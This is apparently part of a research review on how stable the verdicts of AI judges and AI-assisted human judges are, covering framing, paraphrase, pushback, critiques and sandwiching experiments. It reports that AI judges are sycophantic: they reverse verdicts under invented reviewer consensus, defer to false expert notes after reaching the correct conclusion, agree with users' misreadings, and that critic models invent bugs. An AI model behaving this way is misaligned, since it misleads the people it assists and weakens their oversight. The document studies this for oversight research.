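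Across the nine models, the average rate of changed verdicts was 3.7% when the order of the arguments was swapped and 4.9% when identical prompts were repeated. Swapping should only add to the changes seen on identical repeats, so its lower rate probably reflects how the study counted. The paper's worked example counts the share of repeats that differ from the baseline, but one of its results tables counts an item as changed if any of the ten repeats differs, which produces a higher rate than a single repeat would. The swap also used prompts that contained arguments, which may have made the verdicts firmer. For either reason, subtracting 4.9% from 3.7% would not measure the effect of order.

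The 2–9% range is the study's most relevant figure for whether a change that shouldn't matter alters the verdict. It doesn't cover rewording, though, and an AI judge could ignore a random string completely and still react to a synonym. The researchers deliberately left out paraphrases because changing a word or two in a content policy can change what the policy forbids.

The figures may also be too high for ordinary items, because so many of the items tested were borderline. The researchers tested an unselected sample from one dataset, but only with the pushback tests described next.

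### Pushback and false cues

*Jagged Judges* also tested how often an AI judge changes its verdict when challenged. The scripted challenges ranged from mild doubt to a counterargument, a claim of expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed. In another version, a separate AI model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge on each of up to ten turns. According to the paper's summary, verdicts changed 25–71% of the time under scripted challenges and 62–91% when the separate model wrote them.

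Both ranges are averages over the nine models and run from the steadiest task to the least steady. The 25–71% range matches the results for the invented reviewers on two-way verdicts. On the five-point scale, the same tactic changed 19–66% of verdicts, and a plain counterargument changed as few as 2% on one task. The 62–91% range counts an item if at least one of three persuader models changed the verdict. The average rate after ten turns with a persuader was lower, at 54.5% for two-way verdicts and 44.5% on the five-point scale.

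These tests measure something other than sensitivity to wording because, unlike a random string, they can give a judge a good reason to change a verdict. Someone who hears that three reviewers disagree has a reason to think again, and the AI judge had no way to know that the reviewers were invented. A judge should also sometimes change a verdict in response to a good argument.

The two weaknesses also occur in different models. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts in the trivial tests but 44% under sustained pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 6% in the trivial tests and 7% after a single scripted challenge. A developer who chose an assistant for its resistance to argument could easily get one that is less steady under trivial changes, and vice versa.

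The researchers conclude that pressure mostly makes verdicts worse. Where the correct answer was known, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pushback and 70% under the adaptive persuader moved away from it. But if a judge starts out mostly right, even random changes will mostly be harmful. With two possible verdicts and a starting accuracy of 60%, 60% of random changes would be harmful. The scripted results could be little worse than that, depending on the judges' starting accuracy.

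Scripted pushback changed 12–20% of verdicts on the unselected sample and 18–29% on the borderline items from the same dataset. The adaptive persuader changed roughly 70% of verdicts in both sets, so choosing borderline items inflated the results for scripted pushback much more than those for the adaptive persuader.

An AI judge can also receive false information before it gives any verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Each judge first assessed an agent's work three times without a cue, and its majority verdict was the baseline. It then assessed the work three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite conclusion. With the note, the judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that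 had been correct, depending on the judge and dataset. They still reversed about one in ten when the cue was a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. In a related test, a note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as neutral filler of the same length, which suggests that the harm came from the note's claim rather than from the extra text. The 40% figure therefore mainly measures deference to false testimony. It counts only correct verdicts that became wrong, not mistakes that a note corrected.

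In the pushback tests, one dataset had labels from three people for each item. False consensus changed 26.6% of the AI judges' two-way verdicts on items where the three people agreed and 37.0% where they were split. AI judges thus tend to be easier to move on questions that divide people. In the adoption model, assistance raises the judge's flip rate if she relies on the assistant most where it is less steady than she is, and this result makes that case more plausible. But the split labels measure disagreement between people, and nobody tested how steady each person's own verdicts were.

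### Paraphrases and frames

How often a plain paraphrase changes a model's decision depends heavily on the model. JEV, the AI judge described in the first section, changed about 8% of its decisions when researchers reworded its instructions. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found average rates of 11–23% for three small models with seven or eight billion parameters, which chose between two options in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. The study used paraphrases as a baseline for stronger changes, which kept the facts the same but emphasized other values, drew attention to the short or long term, or used more vivid language. These stronger changes altered 28.6% of decisions on average.

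Emphasizing other values changed the most verdicts, 36–47%. Vivid language changed 9–17%, no more than plain paraphrases did. Hwang and colleagues also framed the dilemmas to favor whichever option the model had originally rejected, so their figures come from deliberate attempts to change its verdict. A person who happened to phrase the same dilemma differently would probably have less effect.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a milder change on seven models. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described the odds as either a gain or a loss. For example, a treatment might have "a 60% chance of success" or "a 40% chance of not succeeding". The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

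The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. Almost all the changes (98.1%) were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. The rate of change ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

Unlike many such studies, this study also measured how often answers changed under comparable conditions when the framing stayed the same. With three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the same version differed in 7.1% of comparisons and answers across the gain and loss versions differed in 34.3%, so most of the effect is due to the framing. Stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced the change across versions to 6.7%. This is a sensible fix, though it works mainly by removing the difference between the two versions.

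Three people also rated 140 pairs of the models' answers on five-point scales, without knowing which version had produced which answer. They rated answers to the loss version as presenting the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23), but there was no clear difference in how certain the answers sounded. The study didn't ask the raters what they would decide themselves, so it doesn't show whether the framing would have reversed a human verdict.

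For a judge who uses such a model as an assistant, a change from "yes" to "uncertain" could matter nearly as much as a reversal, because she may follow the assistant on one page and then have to decide alone on the other. The low reversal rate is reassuring only if she ignores the assistant's hedging.

The choice of answer options can also distort the results in the other direction, making verdicts look less stable than they are. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about moral dilemmas, such as "They should do it" and "They should not do it". Four small models agreed with the positive statement 24% of the time but disagreed with the negative one 77% of the time, so their approval more than tripled if disagreeing with a prohibition counts as approval. But people who read a sample of the responses found that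 the forced choice overstated genuine approval by 38%, partly because it had no option for hedging or declining to take a side. The models' verdicts did change with the wording, but less than the forced answers suggested. Larger commercial models were mostly steadier, although several still shifted substantially.

### Flips that accuracy does not show

Some studies report that paraphrasing left accuracy unchanged, which might suggest that verdicts are stable. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave AI judges step-by-step logs of failed agent runs and asked which step had caused the failure. They had another model reword the agent's reasoning at the faulty step. People checked 60 of the rewordings and judged 56 equivalent and four slightly different. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, but neither change was distinguishable from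 zero.

A change in accuracy is the share of verdicts that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. On the 285 logs in this test, a rise of 1.4 percentage points is a net gain of four correct verdicts. It could come from four corrections and no new errors, or from 54 corrections and 50 new errors.

The width of the confidence interval suggests which is closer. Xu and Gao report a 95% interval from −2.2 to +4.9 points for GPT-4.1, which would be much narrower if only four verdicts had changed. If the logs are independent, an interval this wide implies that about 9% of the verdicts changed between right and wrong, or around 15 improvements and 11 losses. This estimate is rough because several logs could come from the same task. It also leaves out changes from one wrong step to another, which could be common when a log has 30 steps. Some of the changes would presumably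 also have happened if GPT-4.1 had read the same log twice.

In the same paper, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier each found the faulty step in 82 of 163 logs, but both were right on only 36. Each succeeded on 46 logs where the other failed, so their results differed on 56% of the logs despite identical accuracy.

High accuracy in both wordings limits the flip rate, but the limit rises quickly as accuracy falls. A judge who is right 95% of the time in each wording can flip on at most 10% of questions, while one who is right 60% of the time can flip on up to 80%. Unchanged accuracy is therefore good evidence of stability only for a judge who is nearly always right, and researchers choose sandwiching tasks on which unaided judges fall short of that accuracy.

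### Which rates can be compared

The table gathers the rates that come from repeating an item or changing it without adding information. It leaves out pushback and false cues.

| What changed | People | AI models | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, when sorting news texts | At most about 20% (one person) | At most about 7% (GPT-4o) | *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* |
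| Nothing, on other tasks | 32%, including any moves to a tie (ten people after three days) | 1–12% (nine AI judges); 7% (three models giving advice) | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*; *Jagged Judges*; Zhang and colleagues |
| Order of two arguments | No flip rate | 2–6% (nine AI judges) | *Jagged Judges* |
| Plain paraphrase | No flip rate | 11–23% (three small models) | Hwang and colleagues |
| Gain or loss frame | At least 50% (disease problem) | 32%, including 0.6% direct reversals (seven models) | Tversky and Kahneman; Zhang and colleagues |

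Only the row on news texts compares a person with a model on the same items under the same instructions. The model did better, as we might expect, but one person and one older model are weak evidence.

In the next row, the human figure of 32% can't be compared with the AI judges' 1–12%. The people chose the answer they liked better, with no right or wrong choice, and chose again three days later. Most of the AI judges' tasks had a correct answer on record, and many of the models ran with deliberate randomness turned off, which makes their verdicts change less often and has no equivalent for people.

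The framing row has a similar problem. The disease problem made people choose between two options, but "uncertain" was also an available answer for the models, and nearly all their changes involved it. The human figure also comes from a single problem built to show the effect, while the AI figure comes from hundreds of varied scenarios.

The most important missing figure is how often people change their verdicts on plain paraphrases, because the adoption model needs that rate as its fH for reworded questions. Researchers can estimate a lower limit by retesting people with the original wording, provided that they use the same kind of question and the same delay. If a person changes 20% of her verdicts on medical answers when nothing has changed, she should change about 20% or more when the questions are reworded. An assistant that changes 8% of its verdicts on those reworded questions would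 then be steadier than she is. If she changes only 5% on the retest, her rate for reworded questions could be above or below 8%, so researchers would have to show her both wordings to find out which of them is steadier.

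## Sandwiching experiments with a chat assistant

The four experiments in this section recorded how far judges followed an assistant, on which kinds of question, and how sure the judges were of the result. In the adoption model, these matter almost as much as flip rates. None of the experiments gives a flip rate for assisted judges, because none collected a verdict on a reworded or reordered version of a question.

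### Eight judges and one model

The first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, used two tests with four options per question. MMLU collects exam questions for school pupils, students and professionals, and many of the questions require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Most educated adults could answer its questions after reading the story properly, so the researchers gave participants only five minutes. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. Its input included the story for QuALITY, but on both tests participants had to ask it the question themselves, in whatever words they liked.

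Five people took each test. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and learned the correct answer after each one. One person in each group did so well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the model could do little to help them, and the researchers left both out of the results. Excluding them fits the design, but it makes people whom the assistant doesn't help harder to notice, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge.

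| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy of the model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy of the model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy of one judge with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Average confidence of a judge alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence of a judge with the assistant | 80% | 75% |
| Calibration error of a judge alone | 6 points | 17 points |
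| Calibration error of a judge with the assistant | 12 points | 7 points |

Judges with the assistant beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tests. They also became much more confident, but this confidence was not always justified. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. With the assistant, it fell by more than half on QuALITY but doubled on MMLU.

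### Asking again, and getting agreement

A reset button let participants clear the assistant's memory of the conversation. The instructions recommended using it, because the assistant rarely contradicted itself and tended to defend its mistakes. On MMLU, participants reset the conversation twice per question on average. On QuALITY they hardly ever did, probably because of the time limit.

One participant had to answer a multiple-choice exam question about why the sociologist Max Weber held that all knowledge is "value-relevant". The participant first asked the assistant this as an open question, then pasted in the opening words of the exam question, and then pasted in the question with its four options, resetting the chat between attempts. The assistant gave compatible answers each time and picked the correct option at the end. Other participants turned each option into a separate true-or-false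 question and reset the chat between questions.

These judges were in effect testing the assistant with their own perturbations, which can make a verdict steadier. If the assistant gives one answer in 80% of fresh conversations and a rival answer in the rest, a judge who asks once on each of two occasions will get different answers 32% of the time. Asking three times on each occasion and taking the majority answer lowers this to 19%.

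Asking again doesn't help if the assistant makes the same mistake every time. One MMLU question was about which leadership style got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was "authoritarian". A participant in the sandwiching experiment opened three separate conversations. In the second, the assistant wrongly ranked democratic groups above autocratic ones, and in the third it rejected "authoritarian" outright. The participant chose "democratic".

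A judge who does catch a contradiction may become less steady, because she is likely to trust the assistant less on that page. If the same contradiction doesn't come up on the reworded page, she may follow the assistant there. Following it on only one page of the pair is the main source of extra flips in the adoption model.

The assistant's tendency to agree with participants could also unsettle verdicts, and more directly. Participants found that it readily accepted corrections, which was useful when they had spotted a real error, but it also went along with their misunderstandings. If a rewording leads a judge to misread the question, an assistant like this may adopt the misreading too. In the earlier example, a judge flips on 20% of questions alone, her assistant flips on 5%, and she adopts its verdict on 60% of questions. If the assistant instead repeats her own view on half of all questions,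 its average flip rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, and her flip rate with help rises from 11% to 15.5%.

Some participants on QuALITY used this tendency deliberately. Once they had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for example by asking why a character was not at a party instead of whether he was there. This worked well when the fact was right, but it could mislead a judge who had the fact wrong, because the assistant might explain something that never happened.

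### What happened when judges pooled their answers

The four judges on each test answered the same questions, so Bowman and colleagues could also combine their answers into a vote. The first two columns come from their results, and the third is the difference between those two. The last column is the expected gain from a simple majority vote if four equally accurate judges made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the three wrong options.

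| | One judge | Vote | Voting gain | Gain with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 57.2% | 66.0% | 8.8 points | about 17 points |
| MMLU, with the assistant | 75.4% | 78.0% | 2.6 points | about 17 points |
| QuALITY, alone | 48.6% | 50.0% | 1.4 points | about 13 points |
| QuALITY, with the assistant | 76.8% | 86.0% | 9.2 points | about 16 points |

On MMLU, the gain from voting fell from 8.8 points to 2.6 when judges had the assistant. Sharing an assistant may have made the judges' mistakes more alike, as in the earlier panel example.

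On QuALITY, by contrast, the gain rose from 1.4 points without the assistant to 9.2 with it. Judges working alone couldn't finish the story in their five minutes, so they had little knowledge to pool. With the assistant, each judge could ask different questions and find different passages. Judges who share an assistant therefore don't have to share its mistakes, at least when they can check its claims against the text.

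Both results are weak evidence. Each gain comes from four people and 100 questions, with a sampling error of roughly five points in either direction. The fall on MMLU could easily be due to chance, and the rise on QuALITY is borderline. The questions also differed between the two conditions, so one set may have contained more questions that everybody finds hard. People tend to make the same mistakes on such questions with or without an assistant, which is one reason all four gains are well below the values in the last column.

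Judges have less room to improve as their accuracy nears 100%, but the last column suggests that this matters little here, since independent judges would gain about as much at 75% as at 57%. The real ceiling may be lower than 100%, though, since judges can't gain much on faulty questions, and published estimates put expert accuracy at 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

The way the researchers counted votes is a more serious problem. They multiplied together the probabilities that the four judges gave to each option and picked the option with the highest product, which gives confident judges more weight. One judge who is certain (which counts as 99%) outvotes three who agree on another answer with 60% confidence. The gains from voting therefore depend on whether the confident judges are right. Assistance made confidence a worse guide to accuracy on MMLU, where the voting gain fell, and a better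 guide on QuALITY, where it rose. These changes in calibration alone could explain the whole pattern, even if the judges' mistakes were no more alike than before.

The votes were also often confident when they were wrong. With the assistant, the combined confidence reached its maximum on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and the vote was right on 81% of those. About 16 of the 22 mistakes were therefore made with near certainty, and rechecking only the uncertain answers would have missed them.

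### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought that their participants' questioning methods, such as resetting the chat, had contributed to their success. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts, which suggest a simpler explanation. On MMLU, judges sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Judges were also less likely to be right if they reset the chat. An unpublished replication with a stronger model found the same pattern, with an average of 3.6 messages before a correct answer and 5.8 before a wrong one. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy.

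They suggest that judges answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. A person and a model could then do better together than either one alone, because each can answer questions the other can't, and no one would have to judge whether the model's arguments are sound. This strategy would stop working once models can answer every question their judges can.

The transcripts alone can't establish this. People ask more about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong, so long conversations would be correlated with wrong answers even if every message helped. The statistical tests also treat 399 answers as independent although only four people gave them, and some results were only just significant (p = 0.042 for sending more than one message, and p = 0.039 for resetting).

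A short calculation makes the suggestion more plausible. If a judge alone gets 57.2% on questions with four options, and is right either because she knows the answer or by a lucky guess, she knows about 43% of the answers. Suppose she gives those answers herself and copies the model's answers to the other 57% of the questions. The model is also right 57.2% of the time, so her accuracy would be 75.6%, and the judges actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that she always recognizes what she knows and that the model does equally well on the questions she doesn't know. Still, judges could have reached the MMLU score without any skill at cross-examination. On QuALITY the same calculation gives only 72%, nearly five points below the actual score, so judges there must have done more than defer to the assistant, and they were able to check its quotations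 against the story.

If judges do behave this way, assistance should make their verdicts much steadier. A judge who knows an answer will probably give it in either wording. The questions she doesn't know are the ones on which she would otherwise guess, and those are also the ones on which she now follows the assistant. Suppose she guesses afresh each time. Alone, she would then flip on about 43% of all questions. If she defers instead to an assistant that flips on 10% of the questions she doesn't know, she will flip on less than 6%. (Real people often repeat a guess, so the true improvement would be smaller.)

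However, her verdicts on those questions are only as good as the assistant's. In the same example, she would be wrong on about a quarter of all questions, usually in both wordings. All of her remaining flips would be transmission, because she changes her verdict only when the assistant's answer changes.

### Chatting about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then tested people who would have very little knowledge of their own to fall back on. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two options, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. (The preprint is inconsistent about which model it was, but the published version names GPT-3.5.)

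The researchers recorded the assistant's answer to every question beforehand, then gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly. Participants answered alone, chatted with the assistant, and then answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. This is a large improvement, but copying the recorded answers would have given 75%, and the gap between 71% and 75% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Participants scored 69% if they had not read the arguments and 73% if they had. The 73% is statistically indistinguishable from 75%, but the two groups' improvements were also statistically indistinguishable from each other (p = 0.43), so the arguments may have helped a little or not at all.

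The arguments made people rely less on the assistant. The average shift towards the assistant's recorded answer would take someone from 50% to 74% if she had read the arguments and to 83% if she had not. People who had read them were also more often right when the recorded answer was wrong. That comparison was exploratory, not planned in advance. The published version reports only overall accuracy for this experiment and calls it preliminary.

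Judges could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they relied on the assistant more when its recorded answer was right. The average shift would move someone from 50% to 82% when the recorded answer was right, but only to 69% when it was wrong. Each of the 192 judges had one question with a wrong recorded answer, and only 72 of them (37.5%) ended up right on it. Together with the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that judges were right about 82% of the time when the recorded answer was right.

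The researchers read all 72 of those successful conversations. In 40 of them, the judge caught the assistant contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In 20, the assistant supported the right answer during the chat, although its recorded answer was wrong, and did not openly contradict itself later. Recchia and colleagues attribute this mismatch to differences in how people phrased their questions and to randomness in the model's replies.

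These 20 cases are the closest thing to observed transmission in the four experiments. The assistant's answer changed for reasons unrelated to the correct answer, and the judge's verdict matched the new answer. These cases make up about 10% of the 192, but the true rate of change was probably higher, because the researchers did not look at conversations that ended in a wrong verdict. They also did not check how often the assistant's recorded answer was right but its answer in the chat was wrong. Such changes would have lowered accuracy, and there may have been more of them, because the recorded answer was right three times as often as it was wrong.

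We can't say how many of the 20 changes came from wording, since the same question can get a different reply by chance. The judges may also sometimes have reached the right answer without the assistant. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to repeat the chats with the same wording and compare the verdicts with and without help.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The main experiment in the published version replaced the chat with a fixed text. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks on the same legal subjects, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then read an answer written by GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and stated their probabilities again. After that, they researched the question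 online for about 20 minutes, without any AI system, and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

The suggestions didn't improve accuracy. Participants who received them got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74% (p = 0.19), so both groups did about as well as if they had copied GPT-4 every time. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). This difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who earned a bonus of $15 for most correct answers, but that group may have been too small to show it.

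On average, online research roughly doubled the odds participants gave to the correct answer. But it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong, whether or not they had the suggestions. Their odds on GPT-4's answer grew by about half as large a factor when it was wrong as when it was right.

Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as confirmation. This may not be a bias, since a person who looks for an error and doesn't find one has some reason to be more confident. If a participant is 75% sure of GPT-4's answer, and her research would lead her to doubt 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, then she should be about 80% sure after finding nothing.

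But if the answer is wrong, she should find the problem in three cases out of ten, and when she does, her confidence should drop to about 33%. Her average confidence over all the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 66%. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding no problem. This supports Recchia and colleagues' preferred explanation, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The evidence is limited because there were only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions on which online sources are misleading could account for much of the rise.

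Research could make verdicts more or less stable. It moved people further from the point at which their verdict would change, so a small rewording that left GPT-4's answer unchanged would be less likely to flip that verdict. But if the rewording changed GPT-4's answer, the same research would probably have made people more confident in the new answer, and the two verdicts would be further apart than before the research. The experiment can't show which effect matters more because everyone read the same text for each question, so the assistant's answer never varied.

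In the preprint, a separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer and 6 for those who also had the suggestions. The unaided group's top two scorers, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and its lowest scorer got 50%.

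If every answer were an independent draw with a 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions. The spread of 12 points therefore reflects real differences between people. A spread of 4 points is less than luck would produce, which can happen if most people get the same questions right and wrong. We would expect this if they all followed the same answers, and it fits the idea that a shared assistant produces shared mistakes. But there were only ten people in the group, the researchers did not assign them to it at random, and the spread of scores is only an indirect sign of disagreement between judges.

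The two versions of the paper report the same figures for the main experiment, but the published version interprets them more cautiously. It limits the null results to the simple methods and settings tested, and says that such strong confirmation bias might not occur with better oversight methods or expert judges. That seems right, particularly for experts, who would be more likely to spot an error in 20 minutes.

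### Letting the assistant ask the questions

In the website experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the AI model asks the questions, which reverses the usual roles in a chat. The person starts with a short request, such as for a recipe-sharing site, and the model breaks the project into a tree of topics. For each topic, it asks the person to choose between options or rank them, and the person can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The model uses the replies to revise the remaining topics, and at the end it writes a full list of requirements for the site.

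Besides simulating users, the researchers hired one non-expert, who worked through ten projects with GPT-5. They had fixed each site's true requirements in advance, and after every three topics they scored the model's document by the share of those requirements it met. The scores rose as the conversation went on. This is weak evidence for the method, because only one person took part and the test did not compare the method with free conversation. Only the simulations made that comparison, and in them GPT-5's documents met 67% of requirements with the new method and 50% with free conversation.

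No one tested whether rewording a request or reordering the options would change the document. The design could make the result more stable or less. A person who picks from a list can't accidentally reword her request. But every choice shapes the questions that follow, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal. If a different order of options changed one early choice, the conversation could end with quite a different document. The scores might still match, because two documents can each meet 67% of the requirements without meeting the same ones.

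## Experiments that vary what the assistant shows: critiques, evidence and verdicts

In a chat, the judge decides what to ask, so two judges with the same assistant can see different things. Other experiments show judges fixed material, such as a list of faults, a set of quotations or a finished verdict, and compare them with people who work alone. This makes it easier to tell which parts of an assistant's output people follow. That matters for stability because a rewording that changes the assistant's output can affect the human verdict only through the parts that judges see and use.

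### Critics that point out faults

The earliest of these experiments tested critique assistance. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI language model to criticize summaries of one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. Paid labellers listed every fault they could find in a summary and rated it from 1 to 7. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful they were, and could adopt any of them with a click.

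Labellers working alone found fault with 54% of the summaries the model had written and gave them an average rating of 5.6. Labellers who saw the model's critiques found fault with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. They edited only about 15% of the critiques they adopted.

The labellers might have been finding real faults or just accepting the critiques' complaints. To find out, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who had planted the flaws also checked the other faults the labellers listed. Overall, they judged 73% of the faults listed without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those listed with critiques.

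So the labellers listed more faults, but about the same share were valid. The average number of valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. If the verdict is simply "sound" or "unsound", one invalid fault can reverse it, so the number of invalid faults matters more than their share. We can't tell from this experiment whether two labellers who saw the same critiques would have agreed, because only one person judged each summary in each condition.

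McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. They trained a critic called CriticGPT and tested it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python. A typical code review took about 50 minutes. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments, and contractors could keep, edit or delete them and add new ones. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but they edited or added comments less often.

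One of the paper's examples is a function that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique correctly identified that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. It also listed read-only access as a problem, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs, though fewer than the reviews CriticGPT wrote by itself. The contractors caught some of the invented bugs but included others.

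These results concern the quality of the reviews, but two smaller experiments in the same paper come closer to measuring verdicts. In one, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

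The 6% is a form of between-judge disagreement. It seems to cover "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so the apparent fourfold increase may reflect which answers were counted. If the critic reported problems in a quarter of the answers and nobody would have marked down the rest, the overall rate with critiques would also have been 6%. The reviewers could also see the critique when they decided whether the problem was real.

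The other experiment had known answers. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two programs passed a set of tests. Seeing critiques of both programs didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs, because the problems were so hard that the model had needed many attempts to produce one working program.

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement between people about the quality of critiques, but not about the code. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a specific known bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. A judge may well be more consistent when checking one specific claim than when forming a general impression, but nobody tested this with verdicts on the code itself.

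### How a list of faults frames the verdict

A critic that mentions only faults gives the judge reasons only to reject an answer. Saunders and colleagues built a critic that had to produce a critique even if the summary was perfect. When an answer is sound, any fault such a critic reports is either false or unimportant, and the judge has to recognize that.

Suppose the judge of the ibuprofen answer reads in a critique that it "does not mention stomach ulcers". This is true, and ibuprofen is a bad choice for someone with an ulcer. But the question was about adults in general, most of whom could take both drugs, according to the answer. The judge now has to decide whether the omission makes the answer unsound, which she might never have considered without the critique.

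Each additional complaint gives the judge another chance to reject a sound answer. Suppose she sees eight baseless complaints, has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one, and marks the answer as unsound if she accepts any. She will reject the answer about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). If she judges the same answer and complaints twice, deciding afresh each time, her verdicts will differ about 45% of the time. With a single complaint, they would differ less than 10% of the time.

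Critiques can also make verdicts more stable. If two people independently mark an answer as faulty with the same probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The rise from 54% to 78% in the summary experiment therefore lowers the maximum expected disagreement from 50% to 34%, whether or not the faults are real. A critic makes verdicts more stable when it moves divided evaluators towards "unsound", and less stable when it raises doubts about an answer that everyone would otherwise have accepted.

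Rewording a page can also change which problems the critic raises. The critic might mention ulcers on the original page and a missing maximum dose on the reworded one. If the judge cares about doses but not ulcers, her verdict flips, and this is transmission even though the critic never gave a verdict. To predict such flips, researchers would have to measure how often rewording changes the complaints that judges would accept.

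McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. Checking whether verdicts are stable would not reveal a consistent bias.

### AI critiques in peer review

Much of the recent work on AI critiques with human judges is about peer review. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a very small test that comes close to measuring how a shared critique affects a panel. The original reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rated a submission 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from the same AI-generated critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper raises the possibility that the critique anchored them, pulling their ratings towards one value.

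The second set of ratings is much closer together, but the four people did not necessarily agree more about the verdict. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. If both groups used that scale, three of the four original reviewers favoured acceptance but only one of the four people in the second group did, so the majority verdict reversed. In that case, the amount of disagreement about whether to accept was the same in both groups, at three of the six possible pairs. With one paper and four ratings in each group, all of this could be chance.

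In a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the field, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human review on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported (60.0% against 48.2%). However, its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. Giving each judge on a panel a separate AI critique may therefore provide much less variety than it appears to.

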